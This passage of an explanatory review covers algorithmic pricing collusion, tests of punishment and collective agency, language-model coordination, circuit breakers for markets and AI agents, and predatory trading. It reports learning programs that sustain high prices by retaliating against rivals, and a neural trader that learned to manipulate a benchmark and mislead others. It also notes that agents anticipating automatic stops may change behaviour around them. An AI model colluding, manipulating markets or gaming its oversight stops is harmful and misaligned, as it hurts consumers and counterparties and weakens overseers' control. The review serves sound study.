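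After the programs had finished learning, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would maximize its profit in that period. The other program then cut its own price, and both prices gradually climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95% of cases, the program that was forced to cut its price earned less overall than if it had kept its price unchanged.

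A stable high price doesn't show whether the programs defend it or have only settled there. If the rival had kept charging 1.78, undercutting it would have been profitable, and the high price would have lasted only because neither program had learned to cut. A response that makes cutting unprofitable makes it more profitable for each program to keep its price high. Such a response also resembles what Nagel called persistence, since one change compensates for another.

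Calvano and colleagues also found that after a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering. They argue that a system simply returning to its resting point wouldn't do this. That argument holds for the bots with a gain of 0.953, whose prices return steadily to $85. It is less convincing for Calvano's algorithms, because a table with 225 situations can connect any pair of prices to any other, and the path back may pass through lower prices by accident.

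Calvano and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from markets where punishment can't work. When they reduced the weight on the next period's profit from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't respond to a price cut, also priced almost competitively. But the profit gain rose slightly when the weight fell further, which the theory of punishment doesn't predict. They suspect that the weight also affects how quickly the programs learn, which would mean the comparison changes two things at once.

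### High prices without punishment

High prices can also result from errors in what the programs learn. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how this happens between programs that have no memory of their rival's prices. For example, suppose two sellers can each charge a high or a low price. They earn $10 each if both charge the high price and $5 each if both charge the low price. If only one seller charges the low price, that seller earns $14 and the other earns $1. In any single round, the low price earns more whatever the other seller does.

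While both programs charge the high price, each one's estimate of its earnings at that price stays near $10. Then one tries the low price, earns $14 and keeps charging it. The other now earns only $1 at the high price, so it soon switches too. Each program then earns $5, and its estimate for the low price falls. Its estimate for the high price has barely changed since it stopped charging that price, so before long the high price looks better again and both programs return to it.

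Each program compares what a high price earned when both prices were high with what a low price earned when both were low, so it has no good estimate of what it would earn by changing its price alone. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling", because the programs experiment independently but their errors become correlated. It produces cycles in which prices are high most of the time. The effect depends on the programs updating their estimates for rarely used prices more slowly than the others, and they prove that it disappears if all estimates are updated at the same speed.

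Better information has a similar effect. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also calculate what every other price would have earned. In a simple market, the first kind could end up near the monopoly price, while the second could end up at the competitive price. Their longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2022), reports the competitive result for programs that give future profits no weight. Later losses can't deter such programs, so punishment can't explain why their prices stay high when they learn only from the price they charged.

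According to *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suspect that programs that experiment too little can appear to collude when they don't. Some programs could be settling at high prices this way, while others could be defending them by punishing price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that under some conditions Q-learning programs charge high prices and never punish anyone, and that under others they learn "grim trigger", a rule that responds to one price cut by abandoning the high price for good.

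Some programs clearly learn to punish a rival that undercuts them. In the simplified market of *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful programs learned a rule called win-stay lose-shift, which repeats an action that went well and changes one that went badly. With only two prices, the rule charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. In the example above, a seller that undercuts such a rival earns $14 and then $5, or $19 over two rounds instead of $20. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a laboratory experiment with human participants, also used an algorithm that had learned to punish a deviation for one period.

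### Testing the punishment

Researchers dispute whether the response to a forced price cut is enough to identify a punishment rule. Den Boer and colleagues showed that non-collusive strategies can produce the same drop and recovery in a version of the market with two prices. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that a price rise also sets off a price war, even though a rise helps the rival.

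Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, combined these tests on 1,024 pairs of programs trained in Calvano's market. They stopped all learning first, so every response came from what the programs had already learned. The original result held up well. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also lowered its price in 960 pairs, from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51, and then both prices recovered.

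The recovery was almost unavoidable. With learning off, the last two prices determine the next two, so each pair follows a fixed path through the 225 situations until it begins to repeat itself. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 situations led the pair to a single price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Recovery was less reliable for pairs of tables filled with random numbers, which returned to their earlier prices in only 70% of trials, against 99% for the trained pairs, and took almost three times as long.

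Lopes de Moraes and De Losso regard the single basin as their most important evidence against punishment. It shows that the recovery isn't evidence of punishment, but it doesn't rule punishment out. Two sellers that follow win-stay lose-shift in the two-price market also return to high prices from every situation, yet they punish undercutting. If one price is high and the other low, both sellers charge the low price next and the high price after that. A rule can also respond to price rises and still deter cuts, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept.

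More direct evidence comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's calculation of what a program could gain by departing from its usual prices. They computed the best possible plan against each program's fixed responses, allowing any number of further price changes, whereas Calvano and colleagues had forced a price cut for one period and then let the program return to its old rule. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and there was only one pair in which neither program could gain anything.

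This can happen in the two-price example if undercutting earns $16 instead of $14 and the rival answers any cut with one round at the low price. A seller that cuts once and immediately returns to the high price earns 16 + 1 = $17 over two rounds, less than the $20 from keeping the high price throughout, so the retaliation deters that plan. It doesn't deter a seller from cutting and staying low while the rival retaliates, which earns 16 + 5 = $21.

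Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their sessions both programs were making a best response at the prices they actually charged, and that the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% figure covers only a single price change, after which the program returns to its own rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained their programs for a fixed two million steps instead of until they were stable. When they trained five more pairs by Calvano's stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that shorter training explains only part of the gap.

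They also matched trained programs with a rival that charged a high price until someone undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it and permanently lost the high price. The programs had evidently not learned a general rule about which rivals retaliate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand and both worked, so the programs' tables were large enough to hold them.

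So for most of these programs, the response to a price cut is probably not what keeps prices high. It does in effect deter a one-period cut, but a rival that searched for a better plan would usually find one. Prices stay high largely because the programs have stopped experimenting and no longer search for better plans.

A more decisive experiment would test why the programs learned their responses. Researchers could train pairs in a market where retaliation has no effect on the other program's profit, while keeping the speed of learning and the amount of experimentation the same. If prices rose just as high, retaliation would not be necessary for high prices. Researchers could also prohibit the prices that a trained program uses to retaliate, restart learning, and see whether it finds another way to make undercutting unprofitable. This would come closer to William James's test, because it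 would block the program's usual method of retaliation instead of only changing the price.

### When the programs meet a new rival

One experiment made pricing programs reach high prices again by new means. Calvano and colleagues split up their trained pairs and matched each program with one it had not trained with. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% because the new partners' tables were not adapted to each other. The programs were still learning, and they restored high prices in less than a tenth of the original training time, though the final profit gain was somewhat lower.

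Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no such recovery in their version, which had learning turned off. They measured prices instead of profits, on a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price. The average fell from 0.669 within the original pairs to 0.134 between algorithms that had not trained together.

The trained responses therefore don't lead to high prices in every market, but the learning process tends to produce them with one partner after another. The process is thus a more robust source of high prices than any particular pair. This doesn't show that the pair has high prices as a goal, since the book bots' multipliers also drove prices up again from a new starting point without having such a goal. In the pricing experiment, each program separately adjusts its actions to earn more, and two such programs tend to end up at high prices.

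A regulator's remedy depends on whether the programs settle at high prices or defend them. Breaking up pairs of programs, for example by bringing in a new competitor, would lower prices only until the programs adapted. If spontaneous coupling keeps prices high, giving the programs information about what other prices would have earned could remove the cause. Forbidding them to use a rival's prices might not help. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) showed that programs can learn to punish their own earlier price cuts without reference to the rival.

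### Prices outside the laboratory

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at those without. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted an algorithm. If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The pattern suggests the gain came from how the algorithms interacted, but it doesn't show whether they punished price cuts or had merely stopped competing. A researcher would need to force a price change or examine the software to find out.

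Calvano and colleagues point out that regulators could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market. They would first have to know what kind of program they were looking for. According to *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Calzolari and Hanspach found that 27% of companies that sell repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning. But *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) says there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing.

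Learning is also slow. With moderate settings, Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take sixteen years at one price change every ten minutes. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but the experiments with unfamiliar competitors suggest that much of that training would be useless against a real one. Prices begin to rise well before learning is complete, however, and methods that update many estimates at once could be faster.

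### Treating a group as one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a more general test than a price cut, one that covers other interventions and other kinds of group. It compares a detailed model of the group's members with a simpler model that treats the group as a single rational agent. A researcher changes something in the detailed model, such as what the members want, and makes the corresponding change in the simpler one. If the two models agree about what happens across a range of such changes, the group counts as a collective agent. This condition, known as causal abstraction, requires the models to agree about more than the group's normal behavior.

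The first example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only objective is to make accurate predictions, and the actor's is to get a high prediction, so neither part's objective is the reward itself.

Suppose action A brings a reward of 3 and action B brings 5. An accurate critic predicts this, and the actor chooses B. If someone changes the reward for A to 7, the critic's prediction changes and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted as much reward as possible would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this single-agent model is a valid abstraction of the detailed actor-critic model when both parts respond optimally. The single-agent model also explains why the whole system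 has an incentive to influence its surroundings, even though no such incentive appears when either part is analyzed alone.

In the second example, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen gains from their own country's pollution but is harmed by the world total. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new pollution levels. They then tested how well the simple model, which has one agent per country, could predict these levels, using a neural network to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in each country's preferences.

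They tried three voting systems. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens pay for the costs their votes impose on others, which gives them a reason to report their preferences honestly. Median voting chooses the middle proposal, and under random dictator, a randomly chosen citizen decides for the country. The baseline in the table is a prediction that changing people's preferences has no effect.

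| Voting system | Reduction in error | Average error, baseline | Average error, one agent per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% (a larger error) | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The first two systems combine citizens' preferences so that each country behaves much as if it had a single preference. Under random dictator, a country's choice depends on who wins the draw, so no single preference predicts it well. This is partly due to randomness, since the baseline also predicts badly. The VCG model's success is partly a result of the setup, because Jørgensen and colleagues gave countries the same form of preferences as citizens and knew that one of their main simplifying assumptions was exactly true for VCG. They present the simulation as a proof of concept.

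The test needs a safeguard against empty answers. If an agent has constant utility, meaning that it is equally satisfied with every outcome, then anything it does is a best choice. Any group, whether a cartel or a pile of gravel, fits this description, and no behavior could contradict it because it gives no definite predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior in the same immediate situation differs between at least two settings of the wider system.

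They also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' rules stay the same whatever happens to the rest of the system, provided that the simple model keeps all the information the members act on. This result applies to the two book bots, whose multipliers would have stayed the same if customers had vanished, and to trained pricing programs once their learning is turned off. This requirement is stricter than Nagel's or Flint's criteria, which allow a thermostat with a fixed rule to count as goal-directed.

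Programs that are still learning could pass as an agent, but probably not as one that pursues the highest joint profit. Calvano and colleagues gave one firm lower costs than the other. A single owner of both firms would have shifted sales toward the lower-cost producer. Instead, the less efficient firm received a disproportionate share of the gain from high prices, and when its rival's costs were a quarter of its own, the total profit gain fell to 71%. Human cartels also often collude without acting as a single owner would, because it is hard to arrange payments that let the efficient firm expand while its partner shrinks.

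### Coordination among language models

Language models can take on different roles in a group, which makes it harder to write down their rules in advance. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for coordination in the record of such a group's behavior. In his game, each member proposes a whole number, and the proposals must add up to a hidden target. Members don't know the group's size or each other's guesses. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

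The group does worse in this game when its members all respond the same way. If the target is 60 and ten members each guess 5, the total is 50. If they all then add 2, the total becomes 70, and if they all subtract 2, it returns to 50. The group hits the target if five members add 2 and the other five keep guessing 5. In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1 in groups of three to fifteen, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

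Riedl measured synergy, which is information that several members' guesses provide together but not separately. For example, someone who knows the result of one coin toss can't say whether two coins match, but someone who knows both results can. One of his measures compares how well the group's present error predicts its next error with how well the members' individual guesses do:

synergy = information in the group's error − sum of the information in each member's guess

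A positive result means that the group's error predicts more than the sum of what each member's guesses predict separately. The measure can miss synergy if several members provide the same information, because it subtracts that information several times. Riedl therefore also used other measures and compared the results with shuffled records that broke the link between members or between a member and its own past guesses.

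In the main experiments, some groups of ten received only the rules, some also received a personality for each member, and some received personalities and an instruction to think about what the others might do. All three kinds of group showed synergy, but only the groups told to think about the others combined stable individual roles with guesses that complemented one another in reaching the target. Groups that received only the rules had strong synergy but little useful coordination, so a high synergy score alone is weak evidence of a shared goal.

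Riedl gave every member the same task, so the target was not a goal that emerged from the group. His results concern how members come to divide the work. A researcher could use the same game to test whether a group keeps pursuing the target by other means. For instance, the researcher could replace one member with a program that always guesses zero and prevent the member that usually compensates from raising its guess. If other members compensated instead, a model of the group as one agent trying to hit the target would predict the change better than a record of each member's past habits.

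## Circuit breakers and processes that go around them

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity when a variable crosses a threshold. US stock exchanges adopted such rules after the crash of October 1987, and Hammond and colleagues suggest similar ones for groups of AI agents. One might expect a halt to end a runaway loop but only delay a system that pursues a goal. If so, someone unsure which kind of process they faced could halt it and watch what happened next.

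The test is not fully reliable, because a pause ends a runaway loop only if something changes during the pause that brings the gain below 1. If Amazon had imposed a one-week suspension on the two bots that priced the book about flies, they would have resumed with the same multipliers, and the price would have passed $23 million a week later than it did.

### What can change during a pause

In a falling market, the feedback loop often involves stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

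The gain of this loop depends on how many stop-loss orders are waiting and how many contracts buyers will take. Suppose investors have placed orders to sell 120 contracts at each point on the way down, and buyers will take 100 contracts at each point. Selling 100 contracts lowers the price by one point, which triggers 120 more sales, so the gain is 1.2. Now suppose a pause gives more buyers time to arrive, and buyers will now take 200 contracts at each point. Those 120 sales lower the price by only 0.6 points and trigger 72 more. The gain is now 0.6, and the chain dies out even though no seller has changed plans.

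A pause can also reduce the total amount of selling. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market that receives erroneous orders and stop-loss orders for a limited period. That period keeps running during a halt, when nobody can place or cancel an order, so fewer of these orders reach the market. This works only if the error ends by itself. A program like Knight Capital's, which was no longer tracking what it had bought and sold, could start again when the market reopened.

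### Five seconds in the E-mini

The pause in E-mini futures trading on May 6, 2010, is probably the best example of a halt that worked. CME Group's rule triggered a pause when waiting stop-loss orders would have moved the price by more than six points. For five seconds, the exchange stopped matching buyers with sellers, but traders could still change or cancel their orders and enter new ones with a specified price.

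In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), CME's executive chairman told Congress what happened in the second before the pause. The E-mini was trading just under 1,070 when several sellers pushed it down to 1,062. At that price, a stop-loss order for 150 contracts took it to 1,058.25, which triggered another order for 150 that took it to 1,056. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and three minutes later the price was 1,097.

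The price rose even though the large seller hadn't stopped. The fund manager's program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when the pause began, and according to FOW it kept selling until 2:51 p.m. So the pause broke the feedback loop without ending the program's selling. The trade association FIA reported that the gap between offers to buy and offers to sell also quickly returned to normal.

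It is uncertain how much of the recovery was due to the pause. Duffy mentions renewed buying at 1,056, which may have begun before the pause, and CME had an interest in showing that its rule worked. He points out that individual stocks, whose exchanges had no such rule, kept falling for minutes. But he also says the stocks had fewer buyers than the E-mini, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

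### Halts followed by more selling

The first market-wide trading halt in the United States began at 2:36 p.m. on October 27, 1997, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average had lost 350 points, and lasted half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the index had lost another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. The thresholds may have added to the selling, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of US exchanges, their industry regulator FINRA and advisers from trading firms. The two thresholds were low and close together, so anyone who waited for the second one risked being unable to sell until the next day.

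China had a similar experience in January 2016. Its new rule halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that on January 4, the rule's first day, the index reached the 7% threshold seven minutes after trading resumed from the halt. On January 7 it crossed both thresholds again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with what investors know.

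If prices fall again after a halt, that doesn't prove that the halt caused the fall or that a feedback loop survived the halt. If bad news makes shares worth less, their price will reach the lower value whenever the market reopens. A halt can therefore delay a process that has neither a runaway loop nor a goal. Interactive Brokers describes a recent case in which news of a tariff pause set off several pauses in stock-index futures trading on April 9, 2025, under CME's current rule.

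On August 24, 2015, the US market had many halts in individual securities rather than one market-wide halt. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the E-mini fell to its limit of 5% below the previous close before the market opened. A newer rule, which the SEC had approved in 2012, then paused trading in individual securities after large, sudden price moves. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* counts 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, or about four each. Most such products are funds whose shares trade like stocks. Some traded far below the value of their holdings, the SEC's chair said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

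The halts could have made prices fall further. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If a halt prevents them from trading the holdings, they may stop buying the fund too, and its price may fall far enough to trigger another halt. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) had raised a related possibility after the flash crash, that traders who couldn't hedge their positions in funds had withdrawn.

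There is little evidence that this happened in 2015. The TRADE reported that the SEC's study found that trading rules had made matters worse, but Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, described the same study as factual, with little or no conjecture. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the pauses to a spike in trading volume and a withdrawal of buyers and sellers. Their findings explain why trading paused but don't show whether one pause made the next more likely.

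### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker can affect prices before it halts trading. If traders expect a halt, they may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling makes the halt more likely. This is called the magnet effect. Chen and colleagues show that it can happen without panic, even in a market that is working well.

Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how much a stock will eventually pay. While the market is open, the price is an average of what the stock is worth to each group, weighted by the groups' wealth. The optimists borrow money to buy extra shares, which is manageable as long as they can sell quickly when the price falls. They can't sell while the market is closed, so they have to sell the extra shares before it closes. The price then falls until the pessimists are willing to buy them.

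For example, suppose the stock is worth $110 to the optimists, who own 90% of the wealth, and $90 to the pessimists. The price is 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 90, or $108. When the market closes, the price has to fall by $18, to $90. If each group owned half the wealth, the price would start at $100 and fall by only $10. This helps explain why a circuit breaker increases volatility more when pessimists own a smaller share of the wealth, a result that surprised Chen and colleagues.

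The optimists start selling before the halt, as the price approaches the threshold. Their selling brings the threshold closer and gives them more reason to sell, so the circuit breaker creates a positive feedback loop. It still makes very large price swings within a day less likely, but medium-sized ones become more common. In the published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), this depends on how much they trade to share risk and how much to speculate irrationally.

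According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers also examined E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. When the market was closer to a threshold, prices were more volatile, sharp falls were more likely and trading was heavier. These patterns fit the model, but bad news could also cause them while pushing the market toward the threshold.

The main evidence against a magnet effect comes from March 2020, when the pandemic set off four market-wide halts. By then, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halted trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halted it again, and a 20% fall closed the market for the day. The table shows the index's losses from the previous day's close.

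| Date | Halt began (Eastern time) | Largest loss that day | Loss at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18% | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83% | 5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the available evidence doesn't support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index kept falling after each halt and stopped at levels unrelated to either threshold. On March 11 it fell 6.07% but didn't reach 7%. But the magnet effect concerns trading before a halt, and three of these halts began within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, one of them after one second. Only the March 18 halt left traders much time to watch the index approach the threshold. The exchanges in the group also run the circuit breakers they were judging.

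Other studies have reached different conclusions. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noticed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the 7% threshold. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull of price limits on individual stocks grew sixfold, by one measure, when the market index came within 3% of a circuit breaker, but the sample was small. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility right after the 2020 halts, but also more buying of the hardest-hit stocks. In *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, Sifat and Mohamad (2020) describe the evidence as mixed and note that market-wide halts are too rare to study easily.

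If the effect is real, better rules might weaken it. Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when volatility, rather than the price, reaches a set level.

### When a detour shows a goal

Trading can also go around a barrier. In 2010, when a stock's price moved sharply, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed its trading in that stock to give more buyers time to arrive. Other venues kept trading it at full speed, and some orders went there instead. Duffy argued that this made some stocks fall further because the other venues had fewer buyers. The CFTC and SEC reported both this view and the opposite one in their preliminary findings, the opposite view being that the slowdown brought in buyers who absorbed some of the selling. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule to halt trading in a stock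 for five minutes in every US market if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

During the 2010 crash, orders went around the obstacle to other venues. This is evidence that sellers wanted to sell quickly, but not that the market was seeking lower prices. A process can go around an obstacle without having a goal, as water does when it flows around a rock. To tell whether a detour shows a goal, an observer has to check which outcome stayed the same when the route changed. In 2010, that outcome was the quick execution of each order. If the other venues had been full of buyers, the orders would still have gone there, and prices would have fallen less.

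A better test of whether a system is pursuing a goal includes a detour that doesn't lead to that goal. A stream will take any downhill channel, even one that ends in a sinkhole, but Romeo, in William James's example, would not climb a wall that took him away from Juliet. If a system tries several routes and keeps to those that produce a particular outcome, it is searching for that outcome.

Anticipation is weaker evidence of a goal in a group than in an individual. Traders who sell before a halt are anticipating a barrier, and each has the goal of avoiding getting stuck with shares. Together, their selling brings on the halt that each wanted to avoid. The traders' foresight doesn't give the market a goal of its own.

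A system that accepts a loss now for a later gain, as a chess program does when it sacrifices a piece, is harder to explain without a goal. A ball in a hollow won't climb a ridge on its own to reach a lower valley. But a hard shake can knock it over the ridge, so a single case isn't enough to show a goal. The system would have to accept losses that lead to the outcome more often than losses that don't.

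A system can also have a goal and fail all these tests. It may be able to find only one route to the goal, or to plan only one step ahead. A halt that stops a process for good therefore doesn't by itself show that the process had no goal.

### Automatic stops for AI agents

AI agents built on language models ordinarily try another strategy when one fails. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent by a loop in which it plans, acts and observes the result. A group of agents may therefore get around an obstacle because each member is pursuing its own task, as the sellers did in 2010.

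Reid and colleagues classify controls on groups of agents partly by who can use them. An automatic stop is easiest to apply when one organization runs every agent, because it can act on the whole group. When several organizations share a system under agreed rules, none of them can control all the agents alone, so they would have to agree on who may stop whose agents and when. On the open internet, no central authority can control all the agents, and an organization that stopped its own would leave everyone else's running, much as trading continued elsewhere when the NYSE slowed down.

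The software that runs an agent can also include checkpoints where the agent needs approval to continue. But approval takes time, and Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s finding that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. That is a reason to make some stops automatic, such as the pauses and returns to earlier strategies that Hammond and colleagues proposed.

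A pause alone relies on conditions improving while the agents wait. In the E-mini, low prices gave buyers a reason to come back. A group of AI agents may have nothing equivalent, so people would have to use the pause to find out what went wrong and fix it. Returning the agents to earlier strategies changes their behavior directly and could bring a loop's gain below 1, but it relies on the earlier strategies being safe and on the problem having come from what the agents learned since.

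Both kinds of stop also need a threshold, and agents that can anticipate a stop may behave differently once it exists. Chen and colleagues warn that regulators who rely on data from before a circuit breaker was introduced can badly underestimate how often it will be triggered, and so set the threshold too tight. Developers could make the same mistake if they set a threshold using records of agents that had never faced a stop.

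## Traders that learn to cause cascades and profit from them

Traders who sell early because they expect a halt are trying to avoid a loss. A trader may also try to profit from a fall it expects, or even start one. Such a trader uses the feedback loop to pursue a goal, although the loop itself still has none.

### Selling alongside a forced seller

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models a market with a few large traders, such as hedge funds, and many long-term investors. A large trader in financial trouble has to sell everything it holds. The long-term investors will buy those shares only at a lower price, and they don't try to profit from short-term swings. The other large traders know who is in trouble, so they know the price will fall.

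In the paper's numerical example, two large traders hold eight shares each and the price is $116. Each share they sell lowers the price by $1, and each share they buy raises it by $1. One trader has to sell all eight of its shares. The other, the predator, sells its eight at the same time, and the price drops to $100. The predator then buys back its eight shares, plus two more that it can afford, and the price recovers to $110.

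The predator sold eight shares at an average of $108 and bought eight back at an average of $104, so it gained $32. If it had kept its shares, the price would have fallen only to $108, and the forced seller would have received an average of $112 a share instead of $108. The predator's trading therefore cost the forced seller $32, the same amount the predator gained.

Without a forced seller, the same trades would earn nothing. The predator's selling would push the price from $116 to $108 and its buying would push it back to $116, so it would sell and buy at the same average price of $112. In this model, a trader can profit only from another trader's effect on the price. Brunnermeier and Pedersen use this point to distinguish predatory trading from price manipulation.

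A predator can also cause the forced sale. Suppose the other trader is solvent, but its lender will make it sell everything if the price falls to $112. The predator can bring that about by selling four shares. It then sells its remaining four alongside the forced seller, and the price again falls to $100. Its gain is

4 × 114 + 4 × 108 − 8 × 104 = $56

The damage can spread, because a lower price reduces the wealth of everyone who holds the shares. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that the more failures traders expect, the more wealth each remaining trader needs to survive. One failure can then bring down several traders that would otherwise have survived.

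They see the crash of October 1987 as a real case. The official inquiry found that some institutions followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, selling mechanically as prices fell. Aggressive trading firms sold because they expected these sales, and their selling set off more portfolio insurance sales.

### The case of Navinder Sarao

Navinder Sarao traded E-mini futures from his parents' house near Heathrow Airport, according to Reuters' *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted that between January 2009 and April 2014 he placed thousands of orders he didn't intend to carry out, some by hand and some with automated programs. This practice, called spoofing, gives other traders a false impression of supply or demand. When they moved the price in response, Sarao traded at the distorted price. He admitted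 making at least $12.87 million, though Bloomberg Law's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Spoofing* (2016) reported that he was accused of making $40 million.

Spoofing depends on other traders' reactions, but those reactions don't have to grow into a runaway cascade. With a gain of 0.5, they double the initial price move (1 ÷ (1 − 0.5)) and then die out. A spoofer can profit from many small moves like this without causing a crash.

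On May 6, 2010, the day of the flash crash, Sarao switched on one of his programs about 14 times. While it was on, its orders made up on average more than 20% of all the sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. Whether these orders contributed to the crash is disputed. Reuters described him as charged with contributing to it, and the National Law Review wrote that his conduct had contributed. But he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, and the spoofing count concerned orders he placed in March 2014.

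Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined the trading down to the millisecond, according to Fortune (2016). They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they blamed market conditions and one large, badly executed sell order, much as the regulators had in 2010.

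Sarao's record partly supports them. He ran the same program on May 4 and 5, 2010, without a flash crash, so his orders were not enough to produce one. The orders may still have worsened the fall on May 6, since buyers were already scarce and a large block of sell orders could have discouraged some of those who remained.

### What programs learn when the reward is profit

Sarao chose to deceive other traders and used programs to do it. A program that learns from its profits might start manipulating the market without anyone intending it to.

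The clearest opportunity involves financial benchmarks, published prices or rates that determine how much other contracts pay. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman point out in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* that the data behind a benchmark often come from parties with a reason to distort it. For example, a trader might lose $1,000 on trades that raise a benchmark by ten cents. If it also owns 50,000 contracts that each pay ten cents more as a result, it gains $5,000 on them, for a net profit of $4,000.

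Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied a neural network that learned by trial and error to trade in a simulated market, with profit as its reward. It learned to accept losses on its trades because it gained more from contracts tied to the benchmark. The traders' combined profit in the market fell, and anyone on the other side of those contracts would lose too. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites the work as a case of a program learning to mislead others about market conditions.

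The program lost money in one place to gain more in another, which is fairly good evidence of a goal. But the simulation involved no cascade. The other traders used "zero-intelligence" strategies, simple rules that set orders partly at random, and they did not learn that anyone was misleading them.

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained a program to trade a single stock alongside 20,000 simulated small investors. Most of these investors tended to buy after the price had risen for a few days and to sell after it had fallen. Training repeatedly varied the program's settings and favored the versions that scored best over 2,000 trading days.

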